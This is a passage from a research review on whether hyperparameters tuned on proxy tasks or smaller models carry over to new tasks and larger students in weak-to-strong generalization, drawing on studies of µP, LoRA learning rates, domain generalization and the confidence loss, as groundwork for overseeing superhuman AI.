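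Some methods' settings carry over much better than others', even within one category. On hit generation, Saturn's 16 configurations ranked similarly across target proteins, with correlations of 0.90 to 0.94 between proteins. GenMol's correlations were near zero, so a configuration's performance on one protein did not help predict its performance on another. On lead optimisation, transfer between proteins was generally weak for all four methods. Settings that worked well when the new molecule needed a similarity of at least 0.4 to the starting molecule did not reliably work well when only that threshold changed, to 0.6.

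An experimenter may have to choose between a few similar proxy tasks and many less similar ones. Simonyan and colleagues tested this by choosing settings on all ten other tuning tasks, whatever their category. Saturn's specificity score dropped from 3.98 to 2.59. ChemLlama's scores rose slightly, from 8.99 to 9.52 on lead optimisation and from 4.09 to 4.23 on specificity, even though its matrix shows that settings transfer less well from single tasks in other categories. Using more proxies apparently reduced ChemLlama's sampling loss by more than their poorer match increased its mismatch loss.

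For the final test, the researchers fixed one configuration for each method in each category. Saturn again led on hit generation and ChemLlama on specificity. The researchers followed their rule against tuning on the 14 test tasks, so the test does not measure transfer loss.

### Defaults tuned on one collection of datasets and tested on another

A program's default settings are also a frozen configuration, since its developers choose them without seeing the user's task. Holzmüller, Grinsztajn and Steinwart (2024), in *Better by Default*, looked for better defaults for learning from tabular data (rows and columns, as in a spreadsheet). They tuned defaults on 118 datasets and tested them on 90 others, for their own neural network, RealMLP, and for XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost, three popular programs that predict by combining many decision trees.

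The new defaults for the tree programs outperformed the programs' own defaults on the test datasets, but did worse on average than settings tuned separately for each dataset. With so many proxies, the sampling loss should have been small, so most of the remaining gap was probably either fixed-choice loss, which no single configuration can avoid, or mismatch between the two collections.

Holzmüller and colleagues took several precautions that a weak-to-strong experimenter would need. They removed from the test collection any dataset that was already in the tuning collection. Many of the tuning datasets were variants of one another (the 71 used for classification formed only 46 groups), so the researchers gave each dataset less weight the more variants it had. The test was also fairly demanding, because some test datasets were about ten times larger than any tuning dataset, with up to 500,000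 rows.

They combined errors across datasets with a geometric mean, after adding 0.01 to each error so that a perfect score on one dataset would not dominate the result. This measure gives more weight to proportionally larger improvements, so cutting the error from 2% to 1% counts for far more than cutting it from 42% to 41%. Unlike an average rank, it doesn't depend on which other methods are in the comparison.

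Holzmüller and colleagues justify testing on separate datasets by citing a study by Shwartz-Ziv and Armon, in which three deep-learning methods did better on datasets from the papers that introduced them than on other datasets. They also discuss earlier work by Probst and colleagues on "tunability", the gap between the best fixed settings and settings tuned for each dataset. Tunability directly measures fixed-choice loss and shows which methods most need tuning. But Probst and colleagues did not test their fixed settings on separate datasets, so they could not measure the other two parts of the transfer loss.

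RealMLP always trains for 256 epochs, then goes back to the epoch with the lowest error on validation examples from the dataset at hand. The overseer of a superhuman system could not choose the epoch this way, because it requires correct labels for the target task. The experiment therefore tests frozen learning rates, schedules and network designs, but not a frozen stopping point.

### One recipe for several language tasks

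T-Few, a recipe for fine-tuning a language model on a few labelled examples, is closer to weak-to-strong training. *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning* (2022) reports T-Few's results on RAFT, a benchmark of 11 text-classification tasks that include spotting complaints on Twitter, assessing terms of service and finding research on AI safety. The researchers used the same recipe for every task, and it ranked among the five best methods.

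The researchers made one exception, listing the possible labels in the prompt only for Banking 77, a dataset of bank customers' queries. An exception like this is harmless if it follows from a visible feature of the task, such as an unusually long list of labels, but it would leak information from the withheld labels if the researchers had made it after comparing test scores.

The result is encouraging because the tasks are varied, and a recipe that failed badly on several of them would not have ranked so high. But the ranking compares T-Few with other methods, not with T-Few under the best settings for each task, so it doesn't measure how much performance is lost by carrying settings over.

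### Shared settings in reinforcement learning

Shared settings did much worse in reinforcement learning. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2024), in *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning*, trained four algorithms on six small simulated control problems, such as balancing a pole on a cart and landing a spacecraft. For each algorithm, they chose the configuration with the best average score over all six problems, ran it many more times on each, and compared it with the best configuration for that problem.

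The shared configuration sometimes scored almost 0.4 lower on a scale from 0 to 1. DeepQ, a neural-network agent, looked reliable when the researchers tuned it separately for each environment. With shared settings, it did worse than choosing actions at random in two of the six environments. Patterson and colleagues also tested a fifth algorithm on 28 other environments and concluded that none of the five performed well with a single configuration.

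The researchers tuned and tested on the same six environments, so these losses come almost entirely from using one fixed choice of settings for all six. Tuning on more proxy tasks would not have reduced them.

In another experiment, the researchers tuned on two randomly chosen environments and tested on all six. With three runs per configuration, only about 40% of simulated experiments ranked the four algorithms correctly. For DQN, another neural-network agent, the score on the spacecraft problem could be almost anything from 0.05 to 0.98, depending on which two environments the researchers tuned on. When they tuned on four of the six, with 100 runs per configuration, they could reliably distinguish DQN from DeepQ but still couldn't reliably distinguish the other two algorithms from each other.

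Sharing settings did reduce the number of runs needed to rank the algorithms correctly. When Patterson and colleagues tuned on all six environments, three runs per configuration gave the correct ranking in all 10,000 simulated experiments. When they tuned each environment separately, three runs gave the wrong order on one environment, Acrobot, 47% of the time, and 30 runs still gave the wrong order 22% of the time. Averaging over several tasks removes much of the noise in choosing a configuration. An experimenter limited to a few runs may therefore do better to spread them over several proxy tasks than to repeat them on one.

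In both the tabular and the reinforcement-learning experiments, frozen settings did worse than settings tuned for each task, so the results conflict less than they seem to. Holzmüller and colleagues could report a success because their new defaults also beat the old ones, while Patterson and colleagues compared shared settings only with the best available settings. The last step of the procedure therefore includes both comparisons. The reinforcement-learning losses were still serious, since some agents did worse than chance.

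Many methods for reusing earlier tuning run a new search on the target task instead of freezing the settings. Klein, Rakotoarison and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source Training Dataset for Foundation Models for Hyperparameter Optimization*, describe methods that start the new search with configurations that did well on earlier tasks, or that use those tasks to narrow the range of values. Such methods can correct a poor starting point, but every step of the search needs a score on the target task, so an overseer without correct labels would have to stop at the starting point.

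### How DomainBed compared ways of choosing settings

Research on domain generalization matches the overseer's problem more closely. A classifier learns from labelled examples in several source domains, such as photographs, cartoons and paintings, and must then recognise the same kinds of object in an unfamiliar target domain, such as sketches. The experimenter has correct labels for the source domains but may not use any from the target. The source domains are therefore much like proxy tasks, but they have the same classes as the target, so they resemble it more closely than proxy tasks might. The experimenter also uses their labels to train the classifier, not just to help choose its settings.

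Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, introduced DomainBed, a set of seven image datasets with several domains each. They trained nine algorithms under 20 random configurations for each target domain, and picked one of the 20 in three ways:

- Pooled validation picks the configuration that does best on held-out examples from all the source domains.
- Leave-one-domain-out validation trains without one source domain, scores the model on it, and repeats this for each source domain. It picks the configuration with the best average.
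- Oracle tuning picks the configuration that does best on held-out examples from the target domain.

These are the accuracies, in per cent, for ordinary training without any special method:

| How the settings were chosen | Colored MNIST | Average of the other six datasets | Average of all seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled validation | 52.0 | 69.5 | 67.0 |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 34.2 | 68.7 | 63.8 |
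| Oracle tuning | 58.5 | 70.7 | 68.9 |

Leave-one-domain-out validation gave worse results, even though it seems to be the better simulation because it tests every configuration on an unseen domain. Most of the difference comes from Colored MNIST, an artificial dataset in which the relation between images and labels changes from one domain to the next, so a configuration that does well on one held-out domain can do badly on another. On the other six datasets, the three selection methods scored within about two points of one another.

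Oracle tuning can also overstate how well a method works. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) is designed to learn features that relate to the labels in the same way in every domain. On average, it scored one point below ordinary training with pooled validation and 0.3 points above it with oracle tuning, mainly because its accuracy on Colored MNIST rose from 51.8% to 70.2%. The 20 candidates included good settings for IRM, but pooled validation on the source domains did not identify them.

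Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a domain-generalization algorithm is incomplete without a way of choosing its settings. They also mention a proposal by Krueger and colleagues to choose settings that do well across all the domains of a separate dataset, which is essentially tuning on proxy tasks. They warn that its success depends on how closely the datasets are related.

### A selection rule tested on new datasets

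Zaveri (2026), in *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, tested whether a more elaborate selection rule would beat pooled validation on datasets that were not used to design the rule. Most of the experiments used image classifiers, and none used a weak supervisor.

The study separates selecting a configuration from developing the rule used to select it. To select a configuration for a target, the rule uses only source-domain scores and no target labels. But Zaveri looked at target scores on some datasets while developing the rule, so its design can still depend on target labels. The finished rule therefore needs meta-validation on other datasets.

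Zaveri began with a simpler rule, which chose settings by combining the average and the worst of the leave-one-domain-out scores. With the main search method, this rule did 0.12 points worse than pooled validation on a set of images and 0.34 points worse on product reviews. Zaveri then designed a new rule in four steps:

1. Generate 64 configurations of six settings: two that control the learning rate, plus weight decay, dropout, label smoothing and one of the optimiser's momentum settings.
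2. Score all 64 on each of the eight target domains in two image datasets, VLCS and Office-Home.
3. Use those scores to design a rule. It keeps the 16 configurations with the best pooled validation scores. From these, it picks the one with the highest leave-one-domain-out average after subtracting the standard deviation across source domains, which favours consistent performance.
4. Freeze the rule and test it on the four camera locations of TerraIncognita and on SVIRO, a set of computer-generated images of the rear seats of ten car models.

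The rule's average gain over pooled validation was 0.097 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.685 to +0.960. It did better than pooled validation on five target domains and worse on nine. On average, it gained 0.444 points on TerraIncognita and lost 0.251 on SVIRO. The overall figure weights the two datasets equally, as Zaveri had planned. Weighting the 14 domains equally would instead give a loss of about 0.05 points. Results for single domains ranged from a gain of 2.7 points at one camera location to a loss of 4.3 points for one car model.

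The interval allows an average gain of nearly a point or a loss of about 0.7, so this does not show that the two rules are equally good. To show equivalence, Zaveri would have had to name in advance a difference too small to matter and then find an interval that fell entirely within that margin. The interval also reflects variation among these 14 domains, so it may understate the uncertainty about new datasets.

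Zaveri tested only one frozen rule on two datasets, with one type of network and a short training run of 200 updates, so the result doesn't show that choosing settings on other domains generally fails. Pooled validation, which also uses only source domains, did reasonably well. On the eight development targets, it came within 0.94 points of the best of the 64 configurations on average, which left little room for a more elaborate rule to improve on it. The median configuration trailed the best by between 2.8 and 9.5 points.

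All 14 configurations that the new rule chose scored higher than the pooled choice on the source domains, but only five did better on the target. The improvement on the source domains was guaranteed, because the rule picks the configuration with the highest source-domain score from a shortlist that includes the pooled choice.

In Zaveri's later analyses, shortening the frozen rule's list from 16 configurations to the top eight by pooled validation made its results worse. Across all four datasets, the top-eight rule scored 0.37 points below pooled validation, while the original rule scored 0.09 above. An experimenter could easily have expected the opposite from the original rule's record. It won five times and lost three when it picked a configuration from the top eight, and lost all six times when it picked one ranked ninth to sixteenth. But that record doesn't show how a top-eight rule would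 perform, because such a rule makes different choices.

Zaveri also compared pooled validation with nine alternatives, choosing the best rule on three datasets and testing it on the fourth. On average, this did 0.425 points worse than using pooled validation every time. A weak-to-strong experimenter with a dozen proxy tasks also has few datasets for choosing a rule, which is a reason to start with the simplest one, such as the best average score, and to require clear evidence before replacing it.

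### Which settings carry over

A good learning rate can carry over between tasks in some groups but not in others. For DQN, Patterson and colleagues found no learning rate that worked well in most of the six environments, but on three of them (Acrobot, Cartpole and Mountain Car), performance was not very sensitive to it. An experimenter with only those three proxies might have concluded that the learning rate hardly mattered. Testing on Puddle World as well would have shown otherwise, since very few learning rates suit both it and Cartpole. The best learning rate also depended on the goal. On Cartpole, 1/512 gave the highest average performance, but 1/128 was better for avoiding complete failures.

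Fine-tuning a language model is probably less sensitive to the choice of settings than reinforcement learning, because the training examples don't change as the model learns, whereas a reinforcement-learning agent's own behaviour determines what it sees next. T-Few's result on RAFT and EleutherAI's use of one learning rate for 25 datasets suggest that a shared value can work, but they don't show how close that value was to the best one for each task.

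Some settings seem to depend mainly on the type of task. In all of Holzmüller and colleagues' tuned defaults for tree programs, each tree trains on a random part of the rows, but few of the defaults also leave out columns. The best depth was less stable, and trees were deeper for predicting numbers than for predicting categories. The researchers caution that some of their values may depend on how they set up the search. In the molecular experiments, the setting β in Genetic-guided GFN controls how strongly the method favours high-scoring molecules. Simonyan and colleagues tried five values, and 50 was best in all three categories, though they checked only one task in each. A weak-to-strong experimenter could reasonably freeze settings like these separately for each type of task, for example with one value for yes-or-no questions and another for preference comparisons.

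Freezing the stopping point has less support. RealMLP's stopping point came from each dataset's own correct labels, and Zaveri used 200 updates throughout, so neither experiment tested whether the best stopping point for one task suits another. In weak-to-strong experiments, the best stopping point varied with the gap between the two models and with the amount of data, which is a reason to doubt that it carries over.

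The weight of the confidence loss and the share of labels to filter out are the settings most likely to depend on label noise. None of the experiments in other fields varied the error rate of the training labels, so they don't measure how strong this dependence is. The evidence from weak-to-strong experiments is limited but also suggests that these settings depend on label noise. Burns and colleagues found that filtering helped only when the weak labels were very bad, and in Lang and colleagues' experiments on BoolQ, the effect of the confidence loss changed with the supervisor. Tuning on a similar task may therefore not be enough if the supervisor is much more accurate on one task than on the other.

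A transfer matrix for the confidence weight would test this directly. With 22 datasets, four weights and three runs per combination, it would take 264 training runs. The experimenter could then check whether a weight tuned on one task performs worse on another when the supervisor's accuracy differs between them or when the tasks differ in kind. If accuracy mattered more, the experimenter could match proxy tasks to target tasks by estimated label quality instead of by subject. The matrix would use all 22 datasets as proxy tasks, so any rule based on it would need new datasets for its final test.

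## Experiments on carrying settings from small models to large ones

A transfer matrix for the confidence weight would show how well the weight carries over between tasks, but only for students of one size. The student that people most want to supervise is usually larger than any they could check the settings on. An overseer could in principle tune on the largest student, because correct answers to the proxy tasks can be used to score a student of any size. But hundreds of training runs on the newest model would cost far too much, and researchers preparing for future models can't experiment on them yet.

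Researchers who pretrain language models have the same difficulty with learning rates, and have studied it much more thoroughly.

### Scaling learning rates with width

The best-developed method is maximal update parametrisation (µP), which adjusts a network's initial weights and learning rates to its width (the number of units in each layer). *Tensor Programs V* (2022) uses µP to copy settings tuned on a small model to a large one.

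A toy network shows why the best learning rate normally changes with width. It has one input, n hidden units and one output. U is the list of its n input weights and V the list of its n output weights. The network multiplies its input by V·U, the sum of the products of matching weights. Under the standard initialisation, the entries of U have variance 1 and those of V have variance 1/n. One training step with a learning rate of 1 adds θU to V and θV to U, where θ depends on the data and the error. The product V·U then changes by

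θ(U·U) + θ(V·V) + θ²(U·V)

U·U is a sum of n squares that average 1, so the step changes the product by roughly nθ, which is about 256θ at a width of 256 and 8,192θ at a width of 8,192. A learning rate that suits the narrow network can therefore make the wide one diverge.

Under µP, the entries of V start with variance 1/n². The learning rate is divided by n for V and multiplied by n for U, so the change becomes

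θ(U·U)/n + θn(V·V) + θ²(U·V)

The first two terms are now about θ each at any width, and the third is small in a wide network. The change is about 2θ whether the network has 256 hidden units or 8,192.

With Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, µP makes the learning rate inversely proportional to width in the hidden and output layers and leaves it unchanged in the input layer. If the best hidden-layer rate is 0.001 at width 256, the rule gives 0.0000625 at width 4,096. Lowering a single rate for the whole network would not have the same effect. Some parts, such as the embeddings that represent words as lists of numbers, change at the same speed at any width, so a lower rate would leave them almost untrained.

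In a small image classifier, the best learning rate shifted about tenfold between widths 256 and 8,192 under the standard parametrisation, and stayed the same under µP. The paper also copied settings to much larger language models:

| Target | Size of tuned model | Size of target | Result with copied settings | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation model | 4 million parameters | 40 million | 35.33 translation score (median) | 35.00 from tuning the target with equal computation |
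| BERT-large | 13 million | 350 million | Test loss 1.683 | 1.731 with established settings |
| GPT-3 | 40 million | 6.7 billion | Validation loss 1.98 | 2.03 with the original settings |

Copying the small model's settings without µP made training diverge for the translation model and BERT-large. The GPT-3 comparison is less reliable because the model with the original settings mistakenly used a different form of attention and also ran at lower numerical precision.

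All of these models started from random weights, whereas a strong student starts from a pretrained model. *Tensor Programs V* warns that µP may not be enough for fine-tuning on small datasets, and that settings may not carry over to different data or tasks. Its list of transferable settings includes the learning rate and its schedule, momentum, the spread of the initial weights and constant multipliers within the network. It lists regularisation settings, such as dropout and weight decay, as not transferable because the right amount depends on both model size and dataset size.

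Burns and colleagues describe the confidence loss as additional regularisation, which would make its weight one of the settings that µP does not cover. µP also does not cover when to stop training, because under µP training time is part of a run's scale, like width.

There is another reason for doubt in the paper's account of why copying is useful. The best learning rate has to stop changing at a small width, while performance has to keep improving at larger ones, or there would be no point in training the large model. Learning rates seem to behave this way, although the paper has no explanation for it. The best confidence weight probably doesn't. As in the two-source model, it depends on whether the student or the supervisor is right more often when they disagree, and a larger student is usually right more often.

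### Later tests of learning-rate transfer in pretraining

Later work has found that the original µP rules are incomplete. In conventional weight decay, each training step shrinks the weights by an amount proportional to the learning rate, so when µP lowers the learning rate for a wider model, it also weakens the decay. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (2025) reports that in practice learning rates transfer well only if the decay is independent of the learning rate, and shows this on LLaMA models with up to about a billion parameters. An experimenter can therefore scale one setting correctly and still get a poor result by ignoring another that interacts with it.

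*Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) points out that the theory assumes a very wide network, relatively few training steps and a fixed amount of data. Real runs take many steps compared with the width, and researchers usually give larger models more data. The paper finds that training becomes unstable if the learning rate for the embeddings is too low, and µP sets this rate much higher than the standard parametrisation does.

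The correct rule also depends on the optimiser. For Muon, a newer alternative to Adam, *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) found that a rule based on the shape of each weight matrix kept the best learning rate stable across model sizes. Rules meant to let experimenters reuse Adam's learning rates transferred poorly.

Instead of deriving a rule from theory, researchers can measure the best learning rate at several sizes and fit a formula. Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, did this with four models of 550 million to 3 billion parameters and obtained

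learning rate = 38.46 × N^(−0.222) × D^(−0.351)

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens (words or pieces of words). Ten times as many parameters lower the rate by 40%, and ten times as many tokens lower it by 55%.

They then trained models with 4 billion and 12 billion parameters, once with the formula and once with µP settings tuned on a 2-billion-parameter model. The formula gave better results on English and Chinese knowledge tests at both sizes. The µP runs also relied on later rules for weight decay and for longer training, so the comparison did not test the width rules alone. The result still suggests that a trend measured on models similar to the target can be more reliable than a general theory.

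### Fine-tuning across model sizes

The width of a pretrained model is fixed, so an experimenter who wants to fine-tune it can't first tune a narrower version of it, as Chen, Villar and Hayou (2026), in *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training*, point out. They instead search for the learning rate on the large model itself, but train only the last of the blocks of layers that make it up. They then adjust the rate for training k blocks:

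- If the computer accumulates updates in 32-bit numbers, they divide the rate by k.
- If it applies them directly to weights stored as 16-bit numbers, they divide by √k, because rounding then cancels many of the small updates.

For a model with 32 blocks, this means dividing the rate by 32 or by about 5.7. The rules matched the results of experiments on models with 1 billion to 7 billion parameters. For the largest model, searching this way and then doing the final full training run took about an eighth of the computation needed to test 16 candidate rates.

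An overseer could use this method to choose a learning rate on the actual student. But Chen and colleagues pick the rate with the lowest training loss. With weak labels, that rule would favour rates at which the student copies the supervisor's mistakes. Training one block could also change how closely the student copies the supervisor, so the method is less suitable for choosing a confidence weight.

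Developers often release a family of pretrained models in several sizes, so researchers can directly test copying settings from a small model to a large one. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) fine-tuned nine models from the Qwen3 and Llama families, with 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters, on four business datasets. They used both full fine-tuning and low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the pretrained weights and trains a much smaller set of added ones.

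| | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Best learning rate | About 0.00003 | 0.001 |
| Change with model size | At most a slight fall | No clear change |
| Effect of dataset on the best rate | Roughly twofold | 1.3- to 1.4-fold |

Using a learning rate of 0.001 for every LoRA run gave a loss less than 0.01 nats higher than tuning the rate for each run. The rule also worked on a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. The researchers had not used this model to fit the rule, and 0.001 was the best candidate for 13 of its 16 combinations of dataset and batch size. O'Neill and colleagues then applied the rule to models with 80 billion and 235 billion parameters, running one LoRA configuration per dataset on each. The results were good, but they don't show how close 0.001 was to the best rate for those models.

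In theory, LoRA's best learning rate should fall as models become wider. *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (Chen, Villar and Hayou, 2026) derives a rate proportional to 1/√width for a common way of initialising the added weights. This may not conflict with O'Neill and colleagues' results. The theory predicts a fall of only 37% between the Qwen3 models with 1.7 billion and 32 billion parameters, whose widths are 2,048 and 5,120. The candidate rates were about three times apart, so the same candidate could easily be the best at both widths.

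The same theory predicts that the best learning rate for a certain version of LoRA matches that of full fine-tuning, and the experiments support this. An experimenter could find the rate with this version of LoRA, using less compute, and then use it for full fine-tuning.

Comparisons between methods can also depend on whether each has a suitable learning rate. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) found that several variants of LoRA reached similar accuracy once tuned. One variant consistently needed a learning rate less than a tenth of ordinary LoRA's, while others needed about the same rate. These ratios were fairly stable across combinations of models and tasks, so an experimenter might do better to fix the ratio between a variant's rate and ordinary LoRA's than to fix the rate itself.

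Choosing too high a learning rate becomes riskier as models grow. At 0.003, the highest rate that O'Neill and colleagues tried, training became unstable mainly in the larger models. None of the 16 runs at that rate improved the Llama model with 8 billion parameters over its pretrained version. If two rates do equally well on small students, the lower one is the safer choice for a large student.

These results support copying a learning rate between model sizes when the training labels are reliable. O'Neill and colleagues' datasets contain answers that a model revised until they passed an evaluation, and the researchers describe the datasets as free of label noise. Weak labels contain many errors, and a learning rate that helps a large student fit the labels may also help it learn the errors.

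### The confidence loss at different sizes

Results from small models can be seriously misleading about settings that limit how much a student imitates its supervisor. In Burns and colleagues' experiments, the confidence loss did slightly worse than plain training with smaller students, so an experimenter who compared the two methods only on those students would have rejected it. With the largest student and smallest supervisor, that choice would have lowered median PGR on language tasks from nearly 80% to about 25%. Adding proxy tasks would not have prevented the mistake, because the confidence loss really was slightly worse for smaller students.

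The maximum weight also depended on the student's size. It was 0.75 for "the largest student models" and 0.5 for the others. The paper doesn't explain the 0.75, but the researchers could have chosen it legitimately in several ways without tuning on the full GPT-4 model. The plural "models" suggests that at least one smaller model also used 0.75, so they may have tuned the weight on that model and reused it for GPT-4. They may also have noticed that larger students did better with higher weights and extrapolated, or reasoned that a more capable student deserves more trust. Nothing in the paper suggests that they used GPT-4's test scores to choose the weight.

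The missing explanation still makes the method harder to reuse. The paper also doesn't give the student size at which the weight changes. Someone training a student a hundred times larger than GPT-4 would not know whether to keep the weight at 0.75 or raise it further.

Other studies that used the confidence loss on small students found little or no benefit. *Generalizing Trust* (2025) paired supervisors of 14 million and 70 million parameters with students of 410 million and 1 billion, and varied the maximum weight from 0 to 1. Higher weights tended to lower the students' scores on measures of trustworthiness, so an experimenter tuning on these pairs would have chosen a weight of 0 or close to it. *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) reports a slight improvement for students from the GPT-2 series. It used a weight of only 0.2, because the loss can be unstable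 when each batch contains few examples. Batch size can therefore affect the choice of weight, which matters if memory limits require smaller batches for larger models.

Results with students of 7 to 8 billion parameters were somewhat better. In *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (2024), the loss raised PGR from 0.42 to 0.51 when a model of 1.4 billion parameters supervised one of about 7 billion. EleutherAI saw only possible signs of a consistent improvement when a model of 0.5 billion parameters supervised one of 8 billion. These studies also differ in their tasks, weights and model families, so they are only weak evidence that the benefit grows with size.

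Results from small models can also be misleading in ordinary fine-tuning. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) trained models of four sizes on the same reasoning data with the same settings. The model with 14 billion parameters first got worse and then improved across a wide range of subjects. On every benchmark, the model with 1.7 billion improved only marginally or got worse, even late in training. An experimenter who tested only the smallest model might have abandoned the data, and stopping the largest at its first decline would have meant missing its later improvement.

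A method that AI agents developed on a student model with 4 billion parameters gave no clear improvement on Claude Sonnet 4.

### Student size, supervisor size and the gap between them

Burns and colleagues got their largest improvement by pairing their largest student with their smallest supervisor. A larger student may need a higher confidence weight because it is more capable, or because the gap between it and its supervisor is wider. When a large student has a fairly capable supervisor, the first explanation would suggest a high weight and the second a lower one.

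It is impossible to change only one of the three quantities if the gap means the student's size divided by the supervisor's:

| Change | Student size | Supervisor size | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger student, same supervisor | Larger | Same | Wider |
| Larger supervisor, same student | Same | Larger | Narrower |
| Both larger by the same factor | Larger | Larger | Same |

An experimenter can distinguish between the explanations by pairing several supervisors with several students and finding the best weight for each pair. If the best weight stays the same when both models grow by the same factor, it probably depends on the gap between them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) used a suitable design, with four supervisors, three students and 15 language tasks. It trained all 12 pairs with the confidence loss to study whether the similarity of two models predicts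 how much the student gains. But its supervisors had 1 billion to 3 billion parameters and its students 7 billion to 9 billion, which is a narrow range for measuring how the best weight changes with size.

The effect of size also differs between tasks, so a trend found on one may not hold on another. With plain training on language tasks, Burns and colleagues found that performance gap recovered (PGR) rose with both the student's size and the supervisor's. On chess puzzles, it rose with the supervisor's size but fell as the student grew. Some large students with very weak supervisors solved fewer puzzles than the same models without any fine-tuning, so the best number of training steps on their supervisors' labels may have been zero.

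It isn't obvious whether a larger student should have a higher confidence weight. Its own beliefs are usually more accurate, which favours a higher weight. But Burns and colleagues found that under plain training, larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors than smaller ones, so they may need less help to avoid imitation.

Recent experiments that vary model size directly have mostly studied other methods. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) trains a student of 8 billion parameters on a signal derived from the difference between two smaller models. The student's average accuracy on maths rose by 6.0 points to 23.0% when those models had 4 billion and 0.6 billion parameters, and by 4.7 points to 21.7% when they had 4 billion and 1.7 billion. The gain was larger when the two supervising models differed more in size, but the student stayed the same size.

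*Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) varied the sizes of the teacher and student during pretraining, with 50 billion training tokens for each. Every smaller teacher made an 8-billion-parameter student worse at predicting text like its training data. But learning from smaller teachers generally helped students predict other kinds of text and perform later tasks. The choice of measure could therefore determine whether the method appears to work at larger sizes.

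The amount of weakly labelled data also complicates comparisons. In another pretraining study, *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), larger students outperformed their teachers only when data was limited. The paper explains that a larger student can represent everything its teacher does, so with enough data it learns to match the teacher. In a simplified model, *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* finds that the student's width and the number of weak labels both matter. Wu and colleagues likewise derive conditions for improvement that combine the number of examples, model size and regularisation. Holding the dataset fixed while changing the student's size may therefore not keep a comparison fair, because the same amount of data can be too much for one student and too little for another.

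### Extrapolating a trend

If the best setting changes steadily with model size, an experimenter can fit a trend on small models and use it to predict the best setting for a large one. As an invented example, suppose that with the same supervisor, the best confidence weight a is 0.25 for a student of 1 billion parameters and 0.5 for one of 10 billion. If a rises by 0.25 with each tenfold increase in size, it will be 0.75 at 100 billion and 1 at 1,000 billion, where the student would ignore the weak labels completely. If instead the odds a/(1 − a), which rose from 1/3 to 1, keep tripling, a will be 0.75 and 0.9 at those sizes. Measurements at two sizes aren't enough to tell which trend is right, and the predictions differ only at 1,000 billion.

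Small measurement errors also grow under extrapolation. If the candidate weights are 0.25 apart, the true best weight could easily differ by 0.125 from the best candidate. The straight-line prediction for a model with 100 billion parameters could then be anywhere from 0.375 to 1.125, even though a weight above 1 makes no sense. The experimenter would need more closely spaced candidates and enough repeated runs to distinguish them.

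Research on learning rates suggests ways to reduce these errors. Zhou and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to the loss at each model size and used the learning rate at its lowest point, so their estimate did not depend on which candidate happened to score best. O'Neill and colleagues judged each possible formula by the loss its predicted learning rates would cause, so differences in learning rate that barely affect performance counted for less. In a weak-to-strong experiment, the experimenter could similarly choose the formula whose predicted weights give the highest average PGR on the proxy tasks.

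Even a carefully fitted trend can bend outside the measured range. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Nonlinearity of Learning Rate Scaling for LLM Training*, pretrained models with 22 million to 707 million parameters and kept the largest for testing. On logarithmic scales, the best learning rate followed nearly a straight line over short ranges but curved upwards at larger sizes, so extrapolation gave too low a rate. They measured the cost as the extra computation needed to reach the same loss as with the best rate:

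| Cost of the smaller runs, as a share of one full run | Extra computation using the ordinary learning rate | Extra computation using the effective learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| 21% | 7.9% | 2.2% |
| 38% | 1.5% | 1.1% |
| 55% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

The effective learning rate measures how much each step changes the direction of the weights, ignoring their overall size. It followed a straighter line, so small experiments predicted it more accurately.

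*Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* notes that once researchers have fitted a trend, they can always redefine the setting so that it stays roughly constant across model sizes. Copying a value is therefore closely related to extrapolating a trend, since copying works when the setting is expressed in units that make the trend flat. µP provides such units for learning rates in pretraining. None of the weak-to-strong studies described here provides them for the confidence weight, so a value of 0.5 or 0.75 may have a different effect on a larger student.

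To test whether student size predicts the best weight, an experimenter could keep one supervisor fixed and measure the best weight on the proxy tasks for students of at least three sizes. They would then choose a formula before testing its prediction on a fourth, larger student, still using proxy tasks. With eight tasks, five weights and three runs of each combination, each student size would take 120 runs. If the prediction failed on the fourth student, there would be little reason to trust the formula for a student ten times larger.

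## How closely the procedure resembles overseeing a superhuman system

Choosing settings on proxy tasks and scoring them on target tasks is a simulation, whether the target brings a new subject or a larger student. Applying the result to people who oversee a superhuman system takes an argument by analogy:

1. The overseers will have some tasks whose answers they can check.
2. They can run weak-to-strong experiments on those tasks and choose settings there.
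3. The tasks they can't check resemble the checked ones in whatever determines which settings are good.
4. Settings chosen on the checked tasks should therefore work on the unchecked ones, and a method that passes the same test on benchmarks earns some trust.

In an appendix on research methods, Burns and colleagues advise researchers to list an experiment's assumptions, because this makes it easier to tell when its results might stop holding. The most doubtful assumption here is that the tasks are alike, but the others also need some defence.

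### Tasks that people can check

People will almost certainly be able to check some tasks, such as exam questions, programs with thorough tests, or forecasts of events that have since happened, but their answers may still contain errors. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that physicists who have a PhD or are studying for one can get up to 40% of questions wrong in sufficiently specialised areas, even when the questions have objective answers.

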